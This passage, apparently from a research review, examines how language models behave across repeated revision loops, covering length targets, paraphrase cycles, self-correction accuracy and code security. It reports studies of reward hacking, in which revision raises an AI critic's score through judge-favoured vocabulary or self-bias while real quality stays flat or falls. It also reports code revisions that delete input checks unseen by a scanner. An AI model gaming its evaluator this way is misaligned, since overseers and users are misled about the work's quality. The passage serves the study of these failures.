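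| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Exact feedback was nearly enough for the two best models to succeed, but they needed repeated revisions. On exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement in 5% of first drafts, 32% after one revision, 63% after two and 96% after four. Among the other models, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B has about a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3 32B but succeeded far more often on exact-length tasks.

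A model might revise well only because its first drafts are easier to fix. To check this, Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revise identical drafts in 240 exact-length cases. Llama succeeded in 76% to 85% of cases and the others in 8% to 34%. On the same drafts, Llama led by at least 42 percentage points. It did slightly better with the other models' drafts than with its own, though those differences could be due to chance.

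### How large are the edits?

To see how models responded to a given error, Jiang and colleagues kept a draft fixed and changed only the target length, so that the feedback asked for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 more or fewer words. They plotted the median change the model made for each request. This response curve is the closest available equivalent of k. For ten open models, they drew the curves from 24 texts and checked them on 48 others. The shapes were similar on the new texts, with rank correlations above 0.85 for every model.

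Gemma 2 9B came fairly close to the requested change in length, both when shortening and when lengthening a draft. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when asked to shorten a draft and added too little when asked to lengthen one. The median change from Qwen3 30B-A3B was zero for every request between a cut of 10 words and an addition of 20. Control engineers call such a range a dead zone. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, had dead zones for many requests to shorten the text.

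In the one-equation loop, a dead zone is k = 0, too small a correction is k between 0 and 1, and too large a correction is k above 1. An overcorrection still helps if it is less than twice the error. Jiang and colleagues did not test their results against this rule, but they published the rates needed to do so for four models: the share of edits that went in the right direction, the share that left the word count unchanged and the share that enlarged the error. The table below is a new calculation from those rates, which cover the 48 check texts.

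| Model | Opposes the error, at most twice its size | No change in length | Wrong direction | Right direction, over twice the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2.6% | 46.2% | 23.1% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 73.1% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 16.8% | 35.9% | 25.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-trained | 36.0% | 49.8% | 2.8% | 11.4% |

Edits in the first column obey the rule and shrink the error, except any exactly twice its size, which the published rates don't list separately. The second column shows stalling, and the last two show edits that enlarge the error. Instruction training made both models much less likely to enlarge an error. After training, Llama more often made useful edits, while Qwen more often left the length unchanged. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the published rates directly show that 26.9% of edits shrank the error and 59.5%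 left the length unchanged.

No model in the table meets the theorem's condition, which has to hold for every edit. The instruction-trained Llama still enlarged the error about one time in five. These failures may be less serious than that rate suggests, because the condition is much stricter near the target. A draft that is 50 words too long improves with any cut from 1 to 99 words, but a draft that is one word too long improves only with a cut of exactly one word. If most of Llama's overshoots came from requests for small changes, which seems likely, its errors would shrink to a few words and then fluctuate, so the loop would stay bounded without settling on the target.

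Other results also suggest that failed loops rarely diverge, at least among stronger models. The seven models that the team accessed online failed on 650 exact-length runs, and 90% of those runs ended at their smallest length error. The base version of Llama is an exception. In full revision runs, it changed the length by 86 words on average, even at steps where the error was 50 words or less. This figure is the average error of a baseline in which Jiang and colleagues predicted no change in length, so it equals the average size of the edit.

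Response curves fitted to single edits carried over poorly to a running loop. For nine models, the team used the curves to predict edits in full runs on other texts. A model's own curve missed by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.5 for one curve shared by all models, so the differences between models were real. But for six of the nine, including the instruction-trained Llama, the same baseline of predicting no change was more accurate than the model's own curve. A developer who measured k in single-step tests would have been misled about how these loops behave.

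The models may fail to act on information they have taken in. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the base Llama just before it wrote its revision. The classifier correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 90% of the time, but hardly any of the model's edits reduced the error. The team notes that finding this information in the model's internal activity does not prove that the model uses it when writing.

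### Returning drafts and the effect of history

Jiang and colleagues found that most failed runs returned to an earlier draft, which a loop could not do if its error shrank at every step. An exact repeat of an earlier draft appeared in 85% of failed exact-length runs, 79% of failed lexical runs and 90% of failed compositional runs. Some runs settled on a single draft, while 8% to 14% of the failures in each family ended by cycling through two to four drafts.

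The team compared exact-length runs that had not succeeded by the fourth revision. Runs with constant repetition had about one-twentieth the odds of succeeding in the next four rounds compared with runs that had none, after adjusting for the size of the current error and many other factors. The team also continued 144 failed runs to round 32. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them Llama's, and 19 ran out of room for the conversation.

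A gain measured from drafts and feedback alone is unreliable because the next edit also depends on the earlier dialogue. When experiments deleted that dialogue but kept the draft and feedback, Llama and GLM-4 were more likely to stop repeating a draft, and the share of next edits in the right direction rose by 32.5 and 25 percentage points, respectively. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM-4. In a smaller test on 60 stuck GLM-4 drafts, the model stopped repeating the draft at the next step 10% of the time with the full history, 52% with only the last exchange and 67% with no history, but no more than 5% of the runs ever succeeded.

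Deletion can also recreate the original problem. If a model returns its first draft unchanged at the first revision, erasing the history rebuilds the prompt that led to the repeat. Jiang and colleagues found 209 cases in which deletion restored an earlier prompt this way, and the model repeated itself in 199 of them. These early repeats account for much of the harm that deletion seemed to do. Without them, the 61-point drop mentioned earlier for Falcon-H1 7B was 17 points.

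Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found a possible cause of such repetition in six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) acting as agents that call software tools. The probability of a faulty call, measured among four candidate actions, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the transcript contained the call and a true error message. Most of this effect came from having the text of the failed call in the transcript. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement still produced 83% of the effect, while describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of it. An instruction not to repeat the call did not help, and restarting from a clean transcript led to the most repeats. For these models, recording an error made the next step more likely to repeat it, so the feedback had the wrong sign even though its content was correct. Larger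 models may not behave this way.

### Models that resist correct feedback

A word count has an obvious distance from its target, which is unusual. For questions with a right answer, researchers can only count how often feedback leads to a correction. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a critic model that could see the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed. When another model answered a question wrongly, the critic explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and the model then had up to ten rounds to get it right. They tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on nine sets of questions, from competition mathematics to trivia.

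Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. The team used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that the two Claude versions never fixed, and human checkers agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. In 63% to 100% of the unfixed errors, depending on the questions and the version, the feedback was clear and correct but the model did not act on it. Bad feedback explained most of the rest. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong.

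More random sampling helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause and found no clear link with the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions. Because only wrong answers went back for revision, accuracy could not fall, and the experiment could not measure how often feedback changes a right answer to a wrong one.

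Later studies mostly agree. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models made limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns, though the larger Gemini models tended to do better. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that feedback and extra attempts raised GPT-5-Thinking's success rate on puzzles to 68% with one style of prompt, but that with another style, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more detailed. All of these models are now at least a year old. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that resistance to feedback has mostly disappeared in the newest models when a program can report the fault exactly, but those scores do not establish whether the same is true of harder reasoning.

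The content of the feedback also matters. According to *Seq@K* (2026), on a benchmark graded by rubric, critiques based on the rubric repaired many more faults than critiques from a critic that could not see it, which repaired about as many as trying again. In programming, by contrast, being told only that its code had failed helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 a great deal, because the model could often work out why. With this feedback, it scored 17 to 26 points higher on two sets of programming problems than with the same number of independent attempts.

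Some models have the opposite problem and change their answers too readily. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes models trained to solve chemistry problems that were told their answer was wrong, whether it was or not. They abandoned 22 to 32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. In a loop with a fixed k, the size of the change depends on the size of the error, but here it could not have, because the critic's message was the same for right and wrong answers.

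## When a model keeps revising open-ended text, where does it end up?

An essay or a summary has no single correct version, so nobody can measure its error e. Researchers can still measure how much the text changes each round, which shows whether the loop settles. They can also ask a critic or a human reader to score each version, which may show whether the text improved.

### Edits that shrink

The GPT-5.5 experiment by Wu and colleagues is a clear case of a loop that settles. The model revised 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, for ten rounds each. They measured each edit as the share of the text that it changed. At the model's default temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word), the average edit closely followed the curve

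edit size ≈ 0.0585 × 0.4ᵗ + 0.0070

where t = 0 is the first revision. The curve starts at 6.6% of the text, falls to 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1%, and levels off at 0.7%.

The first term matches the one-equation loop with k = 0.6, where each edit is 40% as large as the one before. It matches k = 1.4 equally well, so edit sizes alone can't distinguish a steady approach from a fading oscillation. Telling them apart requires comparing each draft with the one from two rounds earlier.

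The second term seems to come mostly from random sampling. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable next word, the last edit averaged 0.03% of the text, compared with 0.55% at the default setting. The curve doesn't show whether edits of this size cancel out from round to round or slowly add up to a different text.

At temperature 0, every abstract came back unchanged in at least one round, on average after 2.6 rounds, but 4 of the 50 changed again in the last round. That could not happen if the model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, so some randomness must have remained. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at some point, but only 56% did so in the last round. In many of these runs, the model was probably making small random edits and happened to make none in the unchanged round.

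The prompt also encouraged the text to settle by telling GPT-5.5 to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. Because each abstract had only one starting version, the experiment can't show whether two different drafts of the same abstract would end up as the same text, as they would if each revision were a contraction.

### Paraphrases that alternate

If the prompt requires a change in every round, the text has no obvious final version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase human-written sentences, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The text tended to alternate between two versions. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", then "serves as a safeguard" again.

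Wang and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1 by how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier. English sentences averaged 0.60 with Llama 3 70B, 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.86 with Qwen2.5 7B. A text that never changed would also score 1, so a high score alone does not prove a cycle. The better evidence is that even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, while the two groups differed.

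The cycle between two versions probably arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Wang and colleagues found that after a few rounds, the model was nearly as likely to turn the new version back into the old one as it had been to produce the new one. When they also showed the model the previous version and required the next one to differ from both it and the current version, the cycle grew to three versions, as this explanation predicts.

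The loop mostly returned to its cycle after a disturbance. The cycle persisted under random switching among four prompts, alternation among four models, and increases in temperature up to the point where the text became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

In the one-equation loop, overshooting caused a lasting two-step cycle at k = 2. Here the cycle comes from the instruction to change something, since there is no error to overshoot. Tacheny saw no oscillation in repeated paraphrasing, but that experiment measured meaning, which would barely change if the text alternated between two paraphrases. A loop can therefore be at a fixed point in meaning while its wording still cycles.

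### Scores that level off

Some researchers call a loop converged when its score stops changing, even if the text is still changing. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, gave a model a general instruction in every round, such as to avoid bias and stereotypes, without pointing to any specific fault. They tested six tasks, using a small open model, Zephyr 7B, for text and GPT-4 for tasks with images. Scores typically levelled off after the first round on multiple-choice tasks, and within six rounds on average when the task was to remove toxic language.

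Liu and colleagues write of "convergence guarantees", but their evidence is a set of score curves that flatten within five or ten rounds. They also measured how closely Zephyr's internal activity matched a pattern associated with non-toxic text. This measure settled too, as long as the instructions stayed the same. When the team inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activity shifted toward toxicity immediately, even after several rounds of moral instructions.

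Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, used Llama 3.1 8B as both writer and critic over six rounds. An earlier version of the project claimed that each round was a contraction, which would have guaranteed a single fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved that a language model's Lipschitz constant is below one, and because the model can give different outputs for the same input. The remaining proof shows only that the loop stops, which it does because the software limits the number of rounds.

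The distance in meaning between successive drafts, computed from embeddings, fell over the rounds on average, but it fell at every step in only about 5% of the runs. The distance can also be small when the text changes a lot. In one run, the writer had to say whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. Its answer grew from 16 words to 82, then 110, then 162. The distance for the last change was only 0.007, far below the 0.06 threshold at which the software counted a draft as settled.

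Revision did little for quality. The same 8B model scored the drafts from 0 to 1 on measures such as whether the answer followed from the sources provided. On 60 test questions, the average results were:

| Draft returned | Average score |
|---|---|
| First draft | 0.700 |
| After three rounds | 0.671 |
| After six rounds | 0.670 |
| When the meaning stopped changing (3.9 rounds on average) | 0.666 |
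| Highest-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 0.785 |

The differences among the first four rows could be due to chance. Stopping when the meaning settled used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. A single draft can often answer short factual questions like these, so longer writing might benefit more from revision.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft afterwards gained 0.115 over the sixth draft and 0.085 over the first. Shrivastava concludes that the open problem is identifying the best round, not merely knowing when to stop. But this comparison uses the same noisy scores to choose the draft and to measure its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still exceed the average by about 0.115. Some of the apparent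 gain is therefore probably noise, and measuring how much would require a second, independent judge.

### How can the score rise without the quality?

Write the critic's score as

s = q + b

where q is the real quality of the text and b is the critic's mistake, positive when the critic is too generous. An edit can raise the score by improving the text or by making the critic more generous. The loop responds only to the sum. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in ways that don't serve the purpose of the score.

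Nobody has to intend this. Suppose a loop tries many edits and keeps those that raise the score. Suppose also that the changes in q and b are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_b. On average, the real share of any gain in score is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_b²)

If the two standard deviations are equal, half of the gain is real. A rough draft has obvious faults, so σ_q may be large at first. Once the loop has fixed them, most edits barely affect quality. If σ_q falls to a third of σ_b, only a tenth of each further gain is real. And if the average edit to a polished text is slightly harmful, quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

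In the one-equation loop, a biased critic made the same mistake on every draft, which only moved the resting point. With open-ended text, the mistake varies from text to text, so revision can lead to texts that the critic overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a related loop, in which an optimiser repeatedly changed an AI agent to raise a judge's score. The optimiser found that the judge was sensitive to certain keywords, although nothing in the record of earlier changes indicated this. Imitating the vocabulary the judge favoured raised the score more easily than being precise did.

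### Essays and translations

The first direct test with human readers was small and used models that are now old. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started from 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy, the author, revised it. Each run had five revisions. The team varied whether each copy saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 runs each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

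Using the same rubric, 23 paid readers with a background in the humanities also scored the essays. Three readers scored each version, and no reader saw two versions from the same run. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revisions much higher than the readers did. By the last revision, the readers' scores were falling while the judge's stayed high. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge was also too generous, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds.

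Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which had not seen the earlier rounds, score each essay. Its scores stayed close to the readers' scores, so using GPT-3.5 as a judge does not by itself explain the inflation. The gap between the original judge's scores and the readers' scores was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. It was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers, even though one of them then saw more rounds than when both saw only one. The team suspects that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

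In one of the published GPT-3.5 runs, the essay describes how a failed rehearsal taught a student to lead a choral speaking team, and ends with a light remark that the team finished in the top three. Over two revisions, the judge raised the style score from 5 to 8 and the details score from 5 to 9. In the third round, the author model returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered the details score to 7 and asked for more reflection. The author model then deleted the light remark and added stock sentences about empathy and belonging.

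In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the critic's mistake b directly, as the difference between a model's score for its own work and an outside measure of quality, which they call self-bias. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then criticised and revised the translations for ten rounds. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. The software accepted a revision only if the model's own score improved, so that score could never fall. If quality stayed the same, any rise in the score was a rise in self-bias.

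For three models, a graduate student checked 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth, and found no measurable improvement in quality. Self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, which is close to the maximum of 25. One rater and 50 sentences are weak evidence, but an automatic comparison with reference translations gave similar results.

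In one example, the original sentence announced that mice that used to be diabetic no longer were. GPT-4 reversed the meaning and never corrected it:

| GPT-4's translation | GPT-4's own score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −10 | −12 |
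| "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | 0 | −11 |

When a critic with access to the reference translation marked the location, type and severity of each error, GPT-4 fixed the meaning, which it had not done using its own criticism. The human score rose to −1 in two revisions.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the selection argument above. Three open models wrote up to 32 translations of the same sentence and chose the one they rated highest, with no revision. For Llama 2 7B, self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32, so choosing by a flawed score was enough to increase self-bias. By its tenth round, a loop that keeps only higher-scoring drafts has made a similar selection.

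### Drift toward the model's own style

The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, but they were no more accurate. The models also seemed to prefer their own way of writing. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase another system's translations, quality fell, but all three models overrated the paraphrases more than they had the originals.

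*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares revisions of the same argumentative essays by people and by GPT-5-mini. The human revisions changed the meaning less and in more varied directions. The model moved the essays in a common direction, into a region of the embedding space where none of the human essays lay, and it made large changes even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. The comparison covered only single revisions, but if later rounds push the same way, a loop would settle on text the model favors, regardless of what the original writer intended.

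Using several models may not prevent this. In the paraphrasing experiments, one model's text became steadily more predictable to another model over successive rounds. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that different models favour similar wording.

### Code that works but becomes less secure

Repeated revision of code is a useful test because code can pass every check the critic makes and still have security flaws. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, gave GPT-4o ten secure programs in C and Java and asked it to improve them for ten rounds. The programs averaged 2.1 flaws each in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

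The number of flaws depended heavily on the request. Across the experiment, prompts for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, prompts for greater efficiency to 124, vague requests for improvement to 67 and requests for better security to 38. Some of this difference is expected, since new features add code and longer, more complex code has more places for flaws. Even when Shukla and colleagues asked for better security, only 27% of the rounds brought a net improvement, and most of those were among the first three. Later rounds often added subtler flaws, such as misused encryption functions.

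In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 96 runs with GPT-4o. After ten rounds, a program that scans code for known patterns found more flaws than at the start in 43.7% of the runs. When the researchers tested newer models, counting only critical and high-severity flaws, 10.5% of runs got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. None of the four models is current, and because the counting rules differ, the figures don't show how much the newer ones improved on GPT-4o.

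In one experiment with GPT-5-Nano, Chen and colleagues put the scanner inside the loop and rejected every revision for which it reported a new serious flaw. By the scanner's count, no run got worse. But Claude Opus 4.5, reviewing the code separately, found that security had declined in 20.8% of runs, compared with 12.5% when the loop had no scanner. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that checked users' input. The scanner did not flag the deletion because the remaining code matched none of its patterns for flaws.

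Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encourages the model to attempt bolder changes, but the evidence for that is weak. The percentages correspond to about 20 and 12 runs out of 96, a difference that could be due to chance. A gate that combined the scanner with software tests ended at 12.5%, the same as no gate. The safer conclusion is that controlling the scanner's count did not control the flaws that the scanner couldn't detect. Ordinary self-refinement, in which the model criticises its own code, also did little, and 10.4% of runs still showed hidden decline.

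### Can an AI judge tell whether the text improved?

Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare ten of the GPT-5.5 abstracts in their original form, after one revision and after ten revisions. It preferred the tenth revision every time. Average scores out of 5 rose from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0 for conciseness, and from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0 for scientific style. All three versions scored 5.0 for technical fidelity.

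These scores are encouraging but hard to interpret, and no human reader scored the abstracts. The largest edit usually came in the first round, yet scores for conciseness and style rose more over the next nine rounds than in the first. Perhaps the smaller, later edits mattered a great deal, or perhaps Gemini was ranking the three versions against one another and gave the top one full marks.

The perfect fidelity scores also need checking, because other AI judges can miss changes in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether each passage had kept its meaning. They saw one version in which the rest of the passage was unchanged, and another in which Gemma 4 31B, also one of the judges, had rewritten everything except the altered claim.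 The judges were much more likely to miss the alteration when the surrounding text had been rewritten. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed it in 12 of 73 passages without the rewriting and 60 of 77 with it, and Qwen 3.8 27B in 1 of 78 and 27 of 78.

Giving the judges a short checklist of changes to look for, in certainty, frequency and scope, removed most of these mistakes. With it, three judges wrongly approved at most one passage each, though Gemma 4 31B still wrongly approved 19 of 80. For questions with a right answer, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that making the judge commit to its own answer first had a similar benefit, cutting wrong approvals from 72% to about 1%.

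Kaliutau did not test Gemini, and GPT-5.5 changed the abstracts far less than these passages changed, so its revisions may well have kept the abstracts' meaning. But a revision loop surrounds a small change of substance with many harmless changes of wording, which is the combination that misled the judges. After ten rounds, comparing each claim with the original is a better check than asking whether the whole text still means the same thing.

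## Does repeated self-correction make answers more accurate?

When every question has a right answer, researchers can measure accuracy p, the share of questions the model answers correctly, after each round of revision. Each round has a correction rate c, the share of wrong answers it makes right, and a corruption rate w, the share of right answers it makes wrong.

### Two rates and a limit

After a round, the right answers are the ones that survived plus the ones that the round fixed:

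p(t+1) = (1 − w) p(t) + c (1 − p(t))

For a single round this is only bookkeeping, and it holds for any data. It becomes a prediction if c and w stay the same from round to round. Setting p(t+1) equal to p(t) then gives the fixed point

p* = c / (c + w)

and subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation gives

p(t+1) − p* = (1 − c − w)(p(t) − p*)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − c − w. With c = 0.20 and w = 0.05, the limit is 80% and the factor is 0.75:

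| Round | Accuracy, starting at 90% | Accuracy, starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 65% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 78.9% |

The same revision step can lower accuracy when 90% of the answers start out right and raise it when 60% do. If 90 of 100 answers are right, the first round makes 4.5 right answers wrong and corrects 2 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. If 60 are right, it makes 3 wrong and corrects 8, so accuracy rises to 65%.

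This is the one-equation loop again, with the error measured from the limit and k = c + w. Since c and w are both shares, k lies between 0 and 2. If c and w are both 0, nothing changes, and if both are 1, every answer flips in every round. Except at these two extremes, accuracy converges, even when revision makes it worse.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), propose a "stability threshold" for deciding whether to revise. Their rule is to continue only when

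c / w > p / (1 − p)

This condition, c/w > p/(1 − p), is equivalent to c(1 − p) > wp, which means that the round fixes more answers than it spoils. It is also equivalent to p < c/(c + w), which means that the present accuracy is below the limit. In the table, c/w is 4, while p/(1 − p) is 9 at 90% accuracy and 1.5 at 60%. The first loop therefore fails the condition and the second meets it, but both converge to 80%. The condition determines whether accuracy rises or falls, not whether the loop is stable in the control-theory sense. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same inequality and calls it the break-even boundary, which is a better name.

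As a model improves, it becomes harder for self-correction to avoid lowering its accuracy. Reitich points out that the ratio of right to wrong answers, p/(1 − p), is 3 at an accuracy of 75% but 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time and changes more than 1 in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones will lose accuracy even if it fixes every mistake.

Individual answers can keep changing after average accuracy levels off. At the 80% limit in the example, each round makes 4 out of 100 answers wrong and corrects 4 others, so the average stays the same. A user with one question could still get a right answer in one round and a wrong one in the next.

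### Predicting later rounds from the first

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this model on eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight sets of questions. They asked each question again for five rounds, showing each language model only its previous answer. They estimated c and w from a single round and used the formula to predict accuracy in the others. The predictions came close to the measured accuracy, and for Llama 3 8B, c and w stayed nearly constant.

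They also chose starting answers for Llama 3 8B so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were correct. Its accuracy approached the same value each time, which is good evidence for the limit. It also means that when all the starting answers were correct, repeated self-correction made some of them wrong.

In another test, Yang and colleagues had a grader with the answer key keep each right answer as soon as it appeared. This sets w to 0, so the share of wrong answers after t rounds is (1 − c)ᵗ times the starting share. Accuracy rose toward 100%, as predicted. But with such a grader, random guessing would also get there eventually, so this result is weak evidence that the model can correct itself.

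### How much do models fix and spoil?

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). After one round of self-correction, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 on 200 school mathematics problems. Reitich shows that we can infer little from these totals about how often GPT-4 fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. It had only 9 wrong answers to fix, so it fixed between 0 and 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. In a second version of the test, only the wrong answers went back for revision, and the total rose to 195. No right answers could be spoiled, so GPT-4 must have fixed exactly 4 of the 9 wrong ones.

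Newer models do better, though not uniformly. Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of math problems and one set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for o4-mini, and fell for the other four, including GPT-5. The three models that did not lose accuracy all had a w below 0.5%.

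That boundary probably depends on the questions. The break-even value of w is c(1 − p)/p, which is about 0.5% for a model that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes a tenth of its mistakes, and 13% for one that starts at 60% and fixes a fifth.

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found in *Detection Without Correction* that when a model changed its answer during self-correction, the new answer was wrong between 65% and 89% of the time. They argue that more rounds can't help as long as most changes end in a wrong answer. This doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy. Accuracy improves if changes from wrong to right outnumber changes from right to wrong.

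Nilayam and colleagues' figures for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, show why the distinction matters. The model changed 21.7% of its answers, and about a third of the new ones were right, which added 7.4 points to accuracy. Accuracy still fell by 2 points, from 66.5% to 64.5%, so about 9.4% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong, a w of roughly 14%. The paper reports that fewer than 2% of changes began with a right answer, which can't be true here unless something else, such as answers the software could not read, explains most of the 9.4-point loss.

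The effect of self-correction on accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models one chance to revise their answers without outside help. The tasks included finding values that satisfy a logical formula, hard reasoning questions from the BBEH benchmark, and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The rates and limits below are new calculations from their counts of right and wrong answers.

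| Task | Model | Accuracy before and after | c | w | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6%, 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Logical formulas | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7%, 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% | 99% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0%, 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0%, 47.8% | 27% | 23% | 54% |
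| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0%, 85.1% | 25% | 3% | 88% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0%, 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5%, 23.5% | 19% | 52% | 26% |

The limits assume that later rounds would have the same rates as the first, which nobody tested here. Haiku's changes on the two multiple-choice sets could be due to chance, and so could Gemini 3 Pro's.

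Self-correction worked best on the logical formulas. Their solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so a model can recognize a correct answer and keep it. Across the parts of BBEH, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on questions that two AI judges rated easier to verify.

On the expert questions, Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose. The gain may not reflect much correction. Random guessing on five-option questions scores 20%, so a model scoring 11% could improve by changing its answers at random.

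It is less clear whether stronger models fix a smaller share of their mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on a set of mathematics problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. Li suggests that a stronger model's remaining errors are "deeper". But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and fixed 5 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In Stav's data, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fixed about the same share of their mistakes on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, but on the open-ended part Gemini 3 Pro fixed 9% and Flash Lite fixed 24%.

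### When a correction only fixes the format

A grading program usually looks for the final answer in the model's text and marks the response wrong if it finds none. If a model runs out of space before stating its answer, then states the correct answer in the second round, the program records a correction, though the reasoning may not have changed. If the model states the correct answer in the first round but runs out of space in the second, the program records a corruption.

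In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) measured how often this happens, mostly with open models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. They split each change in accuracy into a part from answers that the program could read both times and a part from answers it could read only once. Answers readable only once usually accounted for the larger part in the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were fairly common. For the same models and tasks, self-correction looked harmful with prompts that tended to cut answers short and helpful with better prompts.

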